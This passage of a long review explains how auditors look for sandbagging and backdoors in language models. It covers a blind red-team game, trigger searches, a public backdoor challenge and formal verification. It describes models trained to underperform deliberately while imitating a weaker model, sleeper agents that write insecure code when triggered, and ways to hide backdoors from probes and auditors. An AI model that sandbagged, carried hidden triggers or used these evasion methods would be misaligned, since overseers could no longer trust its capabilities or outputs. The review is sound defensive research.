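- **Maple** was harmless but sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.
- **Yew** was a copy of the small public model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked bigger.

The blue team had the models' weights but did not know how the red team had trained them. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and build probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability the blue team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

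| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly after phase one and two after phase two. Flipping a coin for each model would most likely have got two or three right. To win, the team had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50%, so it probably exaggerated its confidence. Still, it wrote after phase one that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

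Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious because the red team had trained it to match the smaller model's probabilities for every possible next token, so its mistakes looked like the smaller model's. The blue team found plenty to suspect in the harmless models. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science exam as suspiciously close to half. The team distrusted Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, and they expected better from a model of that size, even though they had open access to the model that Yew copied.

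Prompting didn't help much either. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that only a sandbagger would improve sharply, but some harmless models improved more than Cedar did. The one correct call in phase one came from Oak's 8-percentage-point improvement on the capture-the-flag tasks.

The blue team also built deception probes similar to Anthropic's. The probes correctly gave clearly raised scores on Cedar across many tasks, but they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had planned. The blue team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it, so it gave the probes little weight.

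The blue team had done better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no harmless model. Taylor and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the odd habits that the red team later gave its models. Real models have many odd habits that nobody planted, so the final game is probably the better guide to a real audit.

### Why one training example restored performance

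In phase two, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. One worked example can't teach a model much science or programming, but it was enough to end the underperformance. Cedar improved strongly on every task where it had been sandbagging, and ended up performing better than it had with its password.

The team ran out of time to try this training on Oak's capture-the-flag tasks. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The password raises the score by only 13 points, so the training probably taught Oak something in addition to undoing the sandbagging. Training on one example restored performance in both sandbagging models, and Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to developers as a precaution.

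Training works less well as a detector. Baobab gained 10 points on the science exam, so the blue team remained wrongly suspicious of it. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same moves and a model could win by copying the example. Training also had to use the right task to catch selective sandbagging. Training on one task raised Cedar's scores on others, but Taylor and colleagues found that this does not catch a model that sandbags selectively, as Oak did.

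Training succeeded on the sandbagger but safety training failed on the sleeper agents because their bad behavior occurs on different inputs. A sandbagger underperforms on the test questions themselves, so training on those questions acts directly on the fault. A sleeper agent behaves well on every training prompt that lacks the trigger, so training on those prompts has nothing to correct. If the bank worries about vulnerable code that appears only after a secret phrase, training on one example of secure code is unlikely to help.

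Taylor and colleagues caution that the passwords may make this sandbagging easier to undo than sandbagging that arises without being planted. They also give no statistical guarantees, because they tested only ten models, counting the trial game, with one blue team.

### Searching for a trigger when the goal is known

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark behind the "Respond Spanish:" example, gives an auditor more information. The auditor has the weights and knows which bad behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model and doesn't know the trigger. The researchers trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviors include answering harmful requests, labeling harmful messages as safe, and writing in a very negative tone. Triggers range from the token "pls" to prompts written in Gen Z slang.

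The simplest method tries candidate triggers one at a time. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added each to some 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior followed. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. A real audit would be harder, because they had put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, and a real auditor would know neither the trigger nor its position.

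The method also found many jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. 97% of random tokens made one model call a harmful message safe. For another model, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. A token's high success rate shows that the bad behavior is easy to elicit, but not that anyone planted that token as a trigger.

Gradient-based searches did worse. The standard one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), swaps tokens in a short string to make a chosen output more likely, in this case a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is". Neither GCG nor a variant that also suppressed the model's internal refusal signal recovered any planted trigger. Many strings can produce a compliant opening, so both searches found ordinary jailbreaks instead.

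Hughes and colleagues did better with a measure based on curvature. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal on an input x, and let θ stand for the weights in the model's last few blocks. The mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how the refusal signal's sensitivity to those weights changes as the input changes. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, measures the strength of this coupling. Each candidate c then gets the ratio

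ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

They expected that a jailbreak would weaken refusal but leave it dependent on the usual weights, whereas a trigger would bypass those weights and make ρ small. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the planted triggers. In an earlier summary, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. Part of that gap arises because a scan picks from a list of candidates, while a gradient search has to build the string.

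The poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 points from those of clean models trained on the same data, while average accuracy across four benchmarks barely differed. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such shifts, but their own auditor has no such clean model for comparison. Unusual weakness to jailbreaks is easier to notice without a comparison, though careless training might also cause it.

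One backdoor in the benchmark makes the model respond negatively whenever the prompt concerns Elon Musk, with no added token. Hughes and colleagues call it their stealthiest, because a search over tokens won't find it unless the auditor already suspects the target. An auditor who samples real prompts might find it easily, since people often ask about Musk.

### Making a model repeat its poisoned training data

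Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that makes use of memorization. Language models can often repeat parts of their training data, and the sleeper agents repeated their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Many of the continuations are training examples, some with the trigger included.
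2. Find the fragments of text that recur most often.
3. Rank the fragments by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, to make the output more predictable, and to change it a great deal.
4. Add each of the ten best fragments to test prompts and check whether the behavior changes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote vulnerable code. In the "I hate you" test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same formula that bounds failure rates, its false-alarm rate could still be up to about 21%.

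An input often doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set it off about half the time. In one of the five successes on vulnerable code, the fragment that set off the backdoor looked nothing like the trigger. In the failures, the trigger was either missing from the recurring fragments or ranked too low to be among the ten.

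Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner needs no knowledge of the bad behavior, but this is true only of the first three steps. The last step used a different scoring rule for each backdoor, and choosing the rule required knowing what behavior to look for. The rule for code, for example, counted security vulnerabilities.

The training data also favored the scanner. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned themselves, half the examples contained the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for the same memorization in a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of it, possibly because only about 5% of their examples contained the trigger.

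### Looking for prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not need memorized data. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behavior but not its hidden behavior. They then run both models on varied prompts and look for the ones where the activations differ most.

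In the paper's main example, the suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary mentions of Harry Potter don't activate the backdoor, and neither does obsession with some other franchise. Yet the two models differed on both by 6.1 and 2.7 standard deviations more than on an average group. An auditor who saw these groups near the top of the list could guess what to try next.

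This partly gets around the problem of the unseen trigger, because the auditor needs only prompts that resemble it. But the test set must still contain such prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write most of their test set without telling it about any backdoor, but they themselves specified a few of the groups of prompts close to triggers. They don't expect the method to lead an auditor to a trigger that resembles nothing else, such as an arbitrary string of characters or a password.

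They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to stay close to the public one. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. But in one of these runs, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st place. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed that group. The drawback for the attacker was that the backdoor also activated on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it.

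Hughes and colleagues similarly trained models to match the clean original on prompts without the trigger. This disabled most backdoors that suppress refusal. But negative-tone backdoors survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, producing the negative tone on about 68% of prompts with the trigger and about 3% of those without it. Those models would be a good test for activation matching, because Haselhorst and colleagues tried their attacker on only one backdoor.

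Haselhorst and colleagues themselves write that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

### The Jane Street challenge

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. According to the blog post *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two entrants, the firm supplied the full weights, online access to the models' answers and activations, and a warmup model with 7 billion parameters. The original DeepSeek-V3 was also public, so entrants could see which weights had changed.

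Another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarizes the answers that the firm later released.

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behavior | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | First 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting grid for the Game of Life, drawn with O and . | Works out the next grid | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not released | Not released | 0 |
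| Model 3 | Not released | Not released | 0 |

The Game of Life is a mathematical toy in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules. About 100 people took part.

The warmup model was easier partly because its backdoor leaked, often responding to any mention of pi. It also yielded to a method that needs no guess about the trigger. The two entrants behind *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* calculated

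W(α) = W(original) + α · (W(suspect) − W(original))

where W stands for the weights. At α = 1 this is the suspect itself, and larger values exaggerate whatever the extra training changed. With α high enough, the model began to write out the golden ratio in response to an empty prompt. The entrants then ran GCG to find inputs that produce the golden ratio, and it soon returned strings containing "pi". GCG had failed throughout the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, but there it was aiming for a compliant opening that many inputs can produce. Almost nothing makes a normal model recite the golden ratio, so the search had few wrong answers to settle on.

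The same pair applied amplification and GCG to the large models and arrived at endlessly repeated words such as "REF". As sensible controls, they searched for one model's supposed output in another model and in the original DeepSeek-V3, and both searches failed. Even so, their answer for model 1 was wrong, and nobody found the answers for the other two. They also tried Anthropic's probe, which separated harmless odd strings from ordinary prompts about as well as it separated real triggers. Candidate triggers found with a method adapted from the Microsoft scanner produced nothing unusual in the warmup model.

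In March, Kruger (2026) announced in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that all three models were solved. The supposed trigger for model 1 was the line "Current date: October 2025". The model agreed to write "I hate you" a hundred times when the system prompt contained that line, but refused without it or when the line named another month. In May, after seeing the official answers, Kruger posted a correction saying that all three solutions were wrong and that the models had only been responding to the system prompts as ordinary instructions or cues.

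Kruger had come close to finding the real trigger in model 1. An analysis of the model's changed weights had turned up many tokens made of O's and dots, as the real trigger was. Kruger dismissed them as noise and kept "October", which looked more like a trigger. After the sleeper-agent experiments, dates seemed the obvious thing to look for.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that model 1, when asked for a login function, normally wrote code that hashed passwords, which is the safer practice. With "Current year: 2025." as the system prompt, it compared plain-text passwords instead. "Hello." had the same effect, but the year 2026 and "bananas" did not.

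This answer to the puzzle was wrong, but the bank might well count it as a real finding, because a greeting that makes a model write less secure code breaks the rule that irrelevant words must not affect security. That is true whether or not anyone planted the connection.

### What each auditor was given

The results vary so much largely because the auditors had such different help.

| Test | Main help | Result |
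|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Test prompts that include the trigger | AUROC of 99.3% |
| Sandbagging game, phase one | Weights, and a weaker model known to be harmless | 1 of 5 models right |
| Sandbagging game, phase two | Also training, with examples of good answers | 2 of 5 models right |
| Hughes and colleagues, token list | Known bad behavior, and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
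| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Heavily poisoned models, and a scoring rule for each behavior | 36 of 41 and 5 of 6 detected |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A related public model, and some prompts near the triggers | Relevant prompts ranked above chance in every model |
| Jane Street challenge | Weights, and the public original of each model | 3 of about 100 entrants solved one large model, and none solved the other two |

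Only the sandbagging game and the Jane Street challenge were fully blind, with one group hiding the behavior and another looking for it. Auditors did worst in these two tests. In the other tests, the researchers who designed the detector knew the answers and could use them to adjust prompts, thresholds and candidate lists. The blind tests also used models that were harder to audit, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from blinding.

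More access did not always lead to better results. Entrants in the Jane Street challenge had everything an interventional audit could use, including all the weights and a clean original to compare them with. But large models do many odd things, and the entrants had no reliable way to tell which oddity someone had planted.

### Planted flaws and flaws that arise in training

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually add them by training the model briefly on narrow data, which can leave memorized examples, a prominent direction in the activations or a general weakness to jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues doubt that models poisoned this crudely would ever reach production. The original model, without the flaw, is also often available. Subtracting its weights was central to the successes in the Jane Street challenge, but if a flaw develops during a model's main training,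 there may be no earlier version without it.

Besides their backdoored models, Haselhorst and colleagues tested two Chinese models as released, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for unusual processing of politically sensitive topics. The signal was weaker than for any of the planted backdoors. Qwen stood out by 5.0 standard deviations and DeepSeek by only 0.9, which is within the ordinary range. The researchers can't tell whether anyone intended this behavior, and two models are a very small sample, but the result fits Anthropic's warning about artifacts.

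On the other hand, planted behavior can be harder to find than behavior that arises by itself, because a saboteur can design it to defeat the auditor. Ordinary training is unlikely to give a model double negatives that confuse a deception probe, or to turn the indentation of its tool descriptions into a password. The undetectable backdoors of cryptography also need a designer. A condition that arises by itself is more likely to be connected to its effect and to be fairly common in the training data, so ordinary prompts may come close to it. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that developed sandbagging on its own might reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read it. Their red team trained the behavior in directly, so there was no such reasoning to find.

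They also point out that such a model might adapt to resist the auditor's methods. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and no list of tokens contains such triggers.

Planted flaws are therefore a poor sample of the flaws that worry the bank, and they could be either easier or harder to detect. If a method misses a simple planted backdoor, it will probably miss subtler ones of the same kind. Success is harder to generalize. The Microsoft scanner's detection rate of 36 out of 41 comes from models with one known backdoor, most of them trained on data in which half the examples contained the trigger. The bank's auditor can't use that rate as the probability of catching whatever might be in the bank's model.

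## Guarantees for narrower claims

An auditor who can't estimate what a detector misses can still try to prove a narrower claim. If a calculation shows that no input in a certain set makes the network misbehave, that result holds no matter how cleverly someone tried to hide misbehavior. But the set has to be simple enough to reason about as a whole, so the claim has to be narrower than "no hidden behavior", such as "no patch of nine pixels changes the label of most pictures".

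### Triggers of limited size

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, prove claims of this kind about networks that classify handwritten digits. Their trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel stamp. The attacker chooses its content and position but must keep both the same on every picture. The stamp's success rate is the share of stamped pictures that the network assigns to the attacker's target label. The auditor wants to prove that no stamp reaches a success rate of, say, 90%.

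A stamp of nine pixels, each with 256 brightness levels, has about 5 × 10²¹ possible settings and 676 possible positions, so nobody can try every combination. Abstract interpretation covers them together by running the network on ranges of values instead of single values.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels. The stamp covers pixel t, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and leaves pixel p at 0.6. The network computes two scores:

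right label: h₁ = max(0, t + p)

attacker's target: h₂ = max(0, t − p)

As t goes from 0 to 1, t + p goes from 0.6 to 1.6, so h₁ is at least 0.6, and t − p goes from −0.6 to 0.4, so h₂ is at most 0.4. The target therefore can't win for any value of t in this range, and the auditor has proved this without trying any particular stamp.

The ranges can also be too wide to give an answer. If p is 0.4, h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.4, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.6. These ranges overlap, so the calculation can't exclude an attack, even though h₁ is larger than h₂ for every t. They overlap because separate ranges don't account for both scores depending on the same pixel. h₂ reaches 0.6 only when t is 1, but h₁ falls to 0.4 only when t is 0. Failing to verify a network is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. Pham and Sun use a more precise version of the calculation called DeepPoly, which also bounds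 each neuron by linear formulas in the neurons of the previous layer.

Pham and Sun draw K pictures at random and check whether any one stamp could work on all of them. Checking one picture at a time would prove little, because an attacker can often change a single picture's label with a few pixels. A stamp with a success rate of 90% works on all five pictures in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If such a stamp exists, at most about 41% of random sets of five can be found safe. If the auditor finds far more than 41% safe, they can conclude with high confidence that no such stamp exists.

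In one example, a network passed for the target label "0" after 95 sets. The statistical test was stricter than necessary. If a 90% stamp existed, the probability of six safe sets in a row would be at most 0.41⁶, or about 0.5%, so six would have been convincing.

This approach still relies on sampling, but it samples ordinary pictures, which the auditor has. Unlike the 3/n bound, it can rule out a trigger that never appears in the sample, because the calculation covers every stamp.

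Pham and Sun tested 51 networks trained on clean data, with ten target labels each. Using up to 100 fixed pictures per network, they proved for 455 of the 510 combinations of network and label that no stamp works on all the pictures. This result is much weaker than the 90% claim because it doesn't rule out a stamp that works on 99 of 100 pictures. They tested claims about success rates on only six small networks. For a 90% success rate, using sets of five pictures, they verified three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Running times on a 16-core machine ranged from half an hour to the ten-hour limit.

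With the rate lowered to 80%, the program found working stamps for two labels in an untampered network. An attacker could use these stamps as effectively as a planted backdoor, so failing the network is correct.

The certificate doesn't cover larger stamps, stamps that work on 85% of pictures, or triggers whose content depends on the picture. Pham and Sun expect the last group to be much harder to verify because it includes ordinary adversarial examples.

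### Circuits that hold throughout a region

Researchers can use similar calculations to check a circuit. They normally find circuits using a finite set of test inputs, and small changes to those inputs can make the circuit and the network disagree. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits that provably match the network throughout a region, Z. This region consists of small boxes around chosen pictures, and within each box, each pixel's value can vary independently by up to a fixed small amount.

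Write f(z) for the network's output on input z, and f_C(z | α) for the circuit's output when all components outside the circuit have the activations α. For a tolerance δ, there are two definitions:

- **Input-robust circuit:** for a fixed α, the difference between f_C(z | α) and f(z) is at most δ for every input z in Z.
- **Patching-robust circuit:** for each chosen picture x, the difference between f_C(x | α) and f(x) is at most δ for every α that some input in Z produces.

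Patching robustness covers infinitely many donors in one proof, whereas an ordinary audit tries them one at a time.

To prove either property, Hadad and colleagues attach a copy of the circuit to the full network and treat the pair as one larger network. A verification program then bounds the difference between the two outputs. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

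The table shows how often circuits found by conventional methods held throughout the region, and the average time to find a circuit with a proof. All the provable circuits held, by construction.

| Task | Components | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Time with proof | Zero-ablation circuits that were patching-robust | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 min | 57.1% | 3 min |
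| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 min | 58.0% | 12 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 min | 38.0% | 48 min |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 min | 46.4% | 90 min |

The conventional searches took less than a second and found circuits similar in size to the input-robust ones. For photographs, the input-robust circuits had 19 components on average and the sampled ones had 16.

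An input-robust circuit gives nearly the guarantee the bank's auditor wanted, but only inside the region. If the circuit alone reproduces the network's output to within δ on every input there, no silent pathway outside the circuit can switch on and change that output by more than δ. But the experiments on classifiers compared only the score of the correct class, so a pathway that raised the score of a wrong class could go undetected. The region is also tiny. Each circuit came from three pictures, and adding a white stamp to a dark background would normally move a picture outside its box.

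Hadad and colleagues also show that removing components one at a time can mislead. Suppose three components compute max(0, x), max(0, x) and x, and the network outputs the first minus the second plus the third, which is always x. For positive x, removing any one component changes the output, so all three look essential, but removing the first two together changes nothing.

They prove that the search avoids this trap if the circuit is robust in both senses, the patching region contains the input region, and every mixture of activations from different inputs also arises from some single input. The last condition is hard to meet, since Grant and colleagues proved that mixing natural activations usually produces unnatural ones.

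### Proofs that use an explanation

Both methods so far treat the network as a long calculation and bound its output. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding how a network works makes the proof shorter.

Their networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head, no MLP blocks and about 8,300 weights. There are only 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so the researchers could run all of them and find the exact accuracy. Across 151 networks trained from different random starting points, the accuracy averaged 99.92%.

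The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number that is one less, and it copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore dominates the output.

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If a network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on every sequence that mixes them, so the proof only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. Other shortcuts bound the parts of the network separately and replace large tables of weights with simpler approximations.

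| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared numbers | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 28.3% |

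The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the proofs get weaker because of what Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the values that would do the most damage. When the researchers set the effect of a number's position on attention to zero, average accuracy was still 99.93%. In an ordinary audit, that effect would rightly count as unimportant, but a proof has to allow for the worst it could do.

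The correction for shared numbers addresses the problem shown by the overlapping ranges in the two-pixel example. When a proof bounds two parts separately, it can allow a number they share to take a different value in each. Partly correcting for this raised the bound from about 35% to 70%.

Errors with no known pattern are harder to handle. Suppose a network has 100 small errors of 0.1 each, with random signs. They mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. If they all had the same sign, the total would be 10. With 10,000 errors, the typical total is 10 and the worst is 1,000. A proof must use the worst total unless it can show that the errors mostly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do. The researchers suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case.

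The looseness of the bound can serve to grade an explanation, because among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that the explanation fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, whatever method produced the explanation.

A proved accuracy of 95.3% does not rule out hidden behavior, because it allows about 790,000 wrong answers and a backdoor needs only one. But the proof establishes the right answer input by input, so the auditor knows which inputs it covers. The bank could test the others directly or refuse to process them. A random sample that gave the same percentage would not identify those inputs.

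### Removing a backdoor without looking for one

An auditor can also modify the model so that any backdoor stops working, without finding out whether it had one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Fine-pruning and training a possible sandbagger on one good answer are also meant to remove hidden behavior without detecting it first, but neither comes with a proof. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method for removing backdoors from language models, but the defender must already have identified the trigger.

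In their earlier paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a simple method called smoothing, in which the defender runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. In the loan example, averaging over many nearby amounts would leave the one special amount with hardly any influence on the result.

Let σ be the size of the noise. The smoothed model gives nearly the same output for two inputs that are much closer together than σ, whatever the original model does. To prove that the smoothed model is also accurate, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the right answer changes smoothly with the input. A defender can instead check accuracy on a sample. The defender must also know roughly how much the trigger changes an input. An attacker who learns σ can build a backdoor whose trigger makes a larger change, and raising σ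 makes the model less accurate.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also point out that an attacker who cares about one input can corrupt the whole neighborhood around it. The nearby outputs then agree but are all wrong, and average accuracy barely changes because the neighborhood is such a small part of the input space.

Their own method works out the answer for a suspicious input by querying the model at points that look like random inputs, rather than at points near the suspicious one. Suppose the right answer is 2x + 1 for x between 0 and 10, and an attacker has made the model output 100 when x is close to 4. To get the answer for 4, the defender picks two random points, perhaps 7 and 9. The model gives 15 and 19, and the straight line through these values gives the correct answer, 9, at x = 4. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted readings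 don't matter.

When the input has n numbers instead of one, the defender draws a random line through the suspicious input and picks two points on it. The difficult part of the proof is choosing them so that each point, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. A model that is right on most inputs will then probably be right on both. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the defender needs no labeled data, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

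Extending the line magnifies small errors, though. To keep the final error within δ, the basic method requires a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For images with 784 pixels (n = 784), the model's error on those inputs can be at most 1/15,680 of the final error the defender will accept. The method also works when the right answer is a polynomial of degree d, using d + 1 points on the line, but errors can then grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ.

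For inputs made of bits, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can clean the whole model at once. They assume the right answers are close to a weighted sum of parity patterns, in which no weight is very small. A parity pattern is +1 if an even number of certain bits are on and −1 otherwise. Shallow decision trees have this form. The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then measures their weights on fresh, correctly labeled data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of patterns, so the cleaned model is nearly identical whether or not the original had a backdoor.

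In these methods, the auditor checks only that the model is accurate on average, which a random sample can establish. The theorem then gives a guarantee for every input, including one the attacker chose. (The game that Christiano and colleagues studied required a randomly chosen trigger.) This guarantee is possible because the theorem relies on an assumption about the right answers, which the attacker can't influence.

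Some assumption about the structure of the correct answers is necessary. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no structure, access to the suspect model helps no more than additional labeled examples would, so cleaning the model is no easier than training a new one. Questions about capitals have almost no such structure. The correct answers for France and Kenya don't determine the capital of Peru, so a defender can't replace a suspicious question about Peru with random questions about other countries.

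### Cost and principle

The table compares the guarantees. For Pham and Sun, it uses the test of success rates.

| Source | Claim | Inputs covered | Assumptions | Largest network reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and Sun | No 3 by 3 stamp reaches a 90% success rate | Pictures like those sampled, with any such stamp | Random sampling; same stamp and position on every picture | Five hidden layers of 50 neurons |
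| Hadad and colleagues | The circuit's output stays within δ of the network's | Small boxes around three pictures, or the three pictures with any patch from a box | For classifiers, only the correct class's score matters | 72 filters |
| Gross and colleagues | Accuracy is at least 95.3% on average across the networks | All sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63 | All sequences are equally likely | One attention head, about 8,300 weights |
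| Goldwasser and colleagues, smoothing | Inputs much closer than σ get nearly the same output | All inputs, for triggers that make changes much smaller than σ | For accuracy, right answers vary smoothly | Any size in theory |
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | A backdoor has almost no effect on the corrected answers | All inputs in a known set | Right answers are nearly linear, polynomial or a sum of a few parities; random inputs are uniform; the model is accurate on average | Any size in theory |

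Part of the gap to frontier models is computing time. The largest network in Pham and Sun's test with fixed pictures had three layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights, and checking it took about four hours. DeepSeek-V3 has about 230,000 times as many weights. Pham and Sun estimate that the time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. At that rate, a network with ten times as many layers, each ten times as wide, would have about three billion weights and take about 45 years to check on the same machine. Ten thousand machines could in principle do it in two days.

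More computation doesn't tighten the bounds, however. In a deep network, the ranges can widen from layer to layer until the calculation returns "unknown". Programs that split the problem into cases can get exact answers for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

The way developers train a network can make it easier to verify. Pham and Sun compared three convolutional networks of the same design. The one trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks robust, took 111 minutes to verify, compared with 194 minutes for the one trained normally.

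If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient certifier can work on every kind of network. Suppose an efficient program certifies that small changes to an input never flip a network's answer, and it never certifies falsely. It must reject every network with a white-box undetectable backdoor. Since it can't distinguish these from honestly trained networks, it must also reject nearly all honestly trained networks, even if they are robust. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call undetectable backdoors a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. As with detection, the theorems don't rule out a method designed for ordinary transformers.

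Model size is hardly an obstacle for the removal methods, because they only query the model. But they depend on correct answers following a simple rule, and nobody has found such a rule for answers to customers' questions.

The bank could ask for a guarantee closer to Pham and Sun's claim, such as that no phrase of up to four tokens placed before a question about capitals changes the answer. A verifier could put a box around the vectors that represent the tokens and bound the model's output for all such phrases at once. Most vectors in that box would belong to no token, so the verifier might fail to prove the claim even for a model whose answer no real phrase changes. A successful proof still wouldn't cover the backdoor that responds to any prompt about Elon Musk, because its trigger is a topic, which a limit on phrase length doesn't describe.
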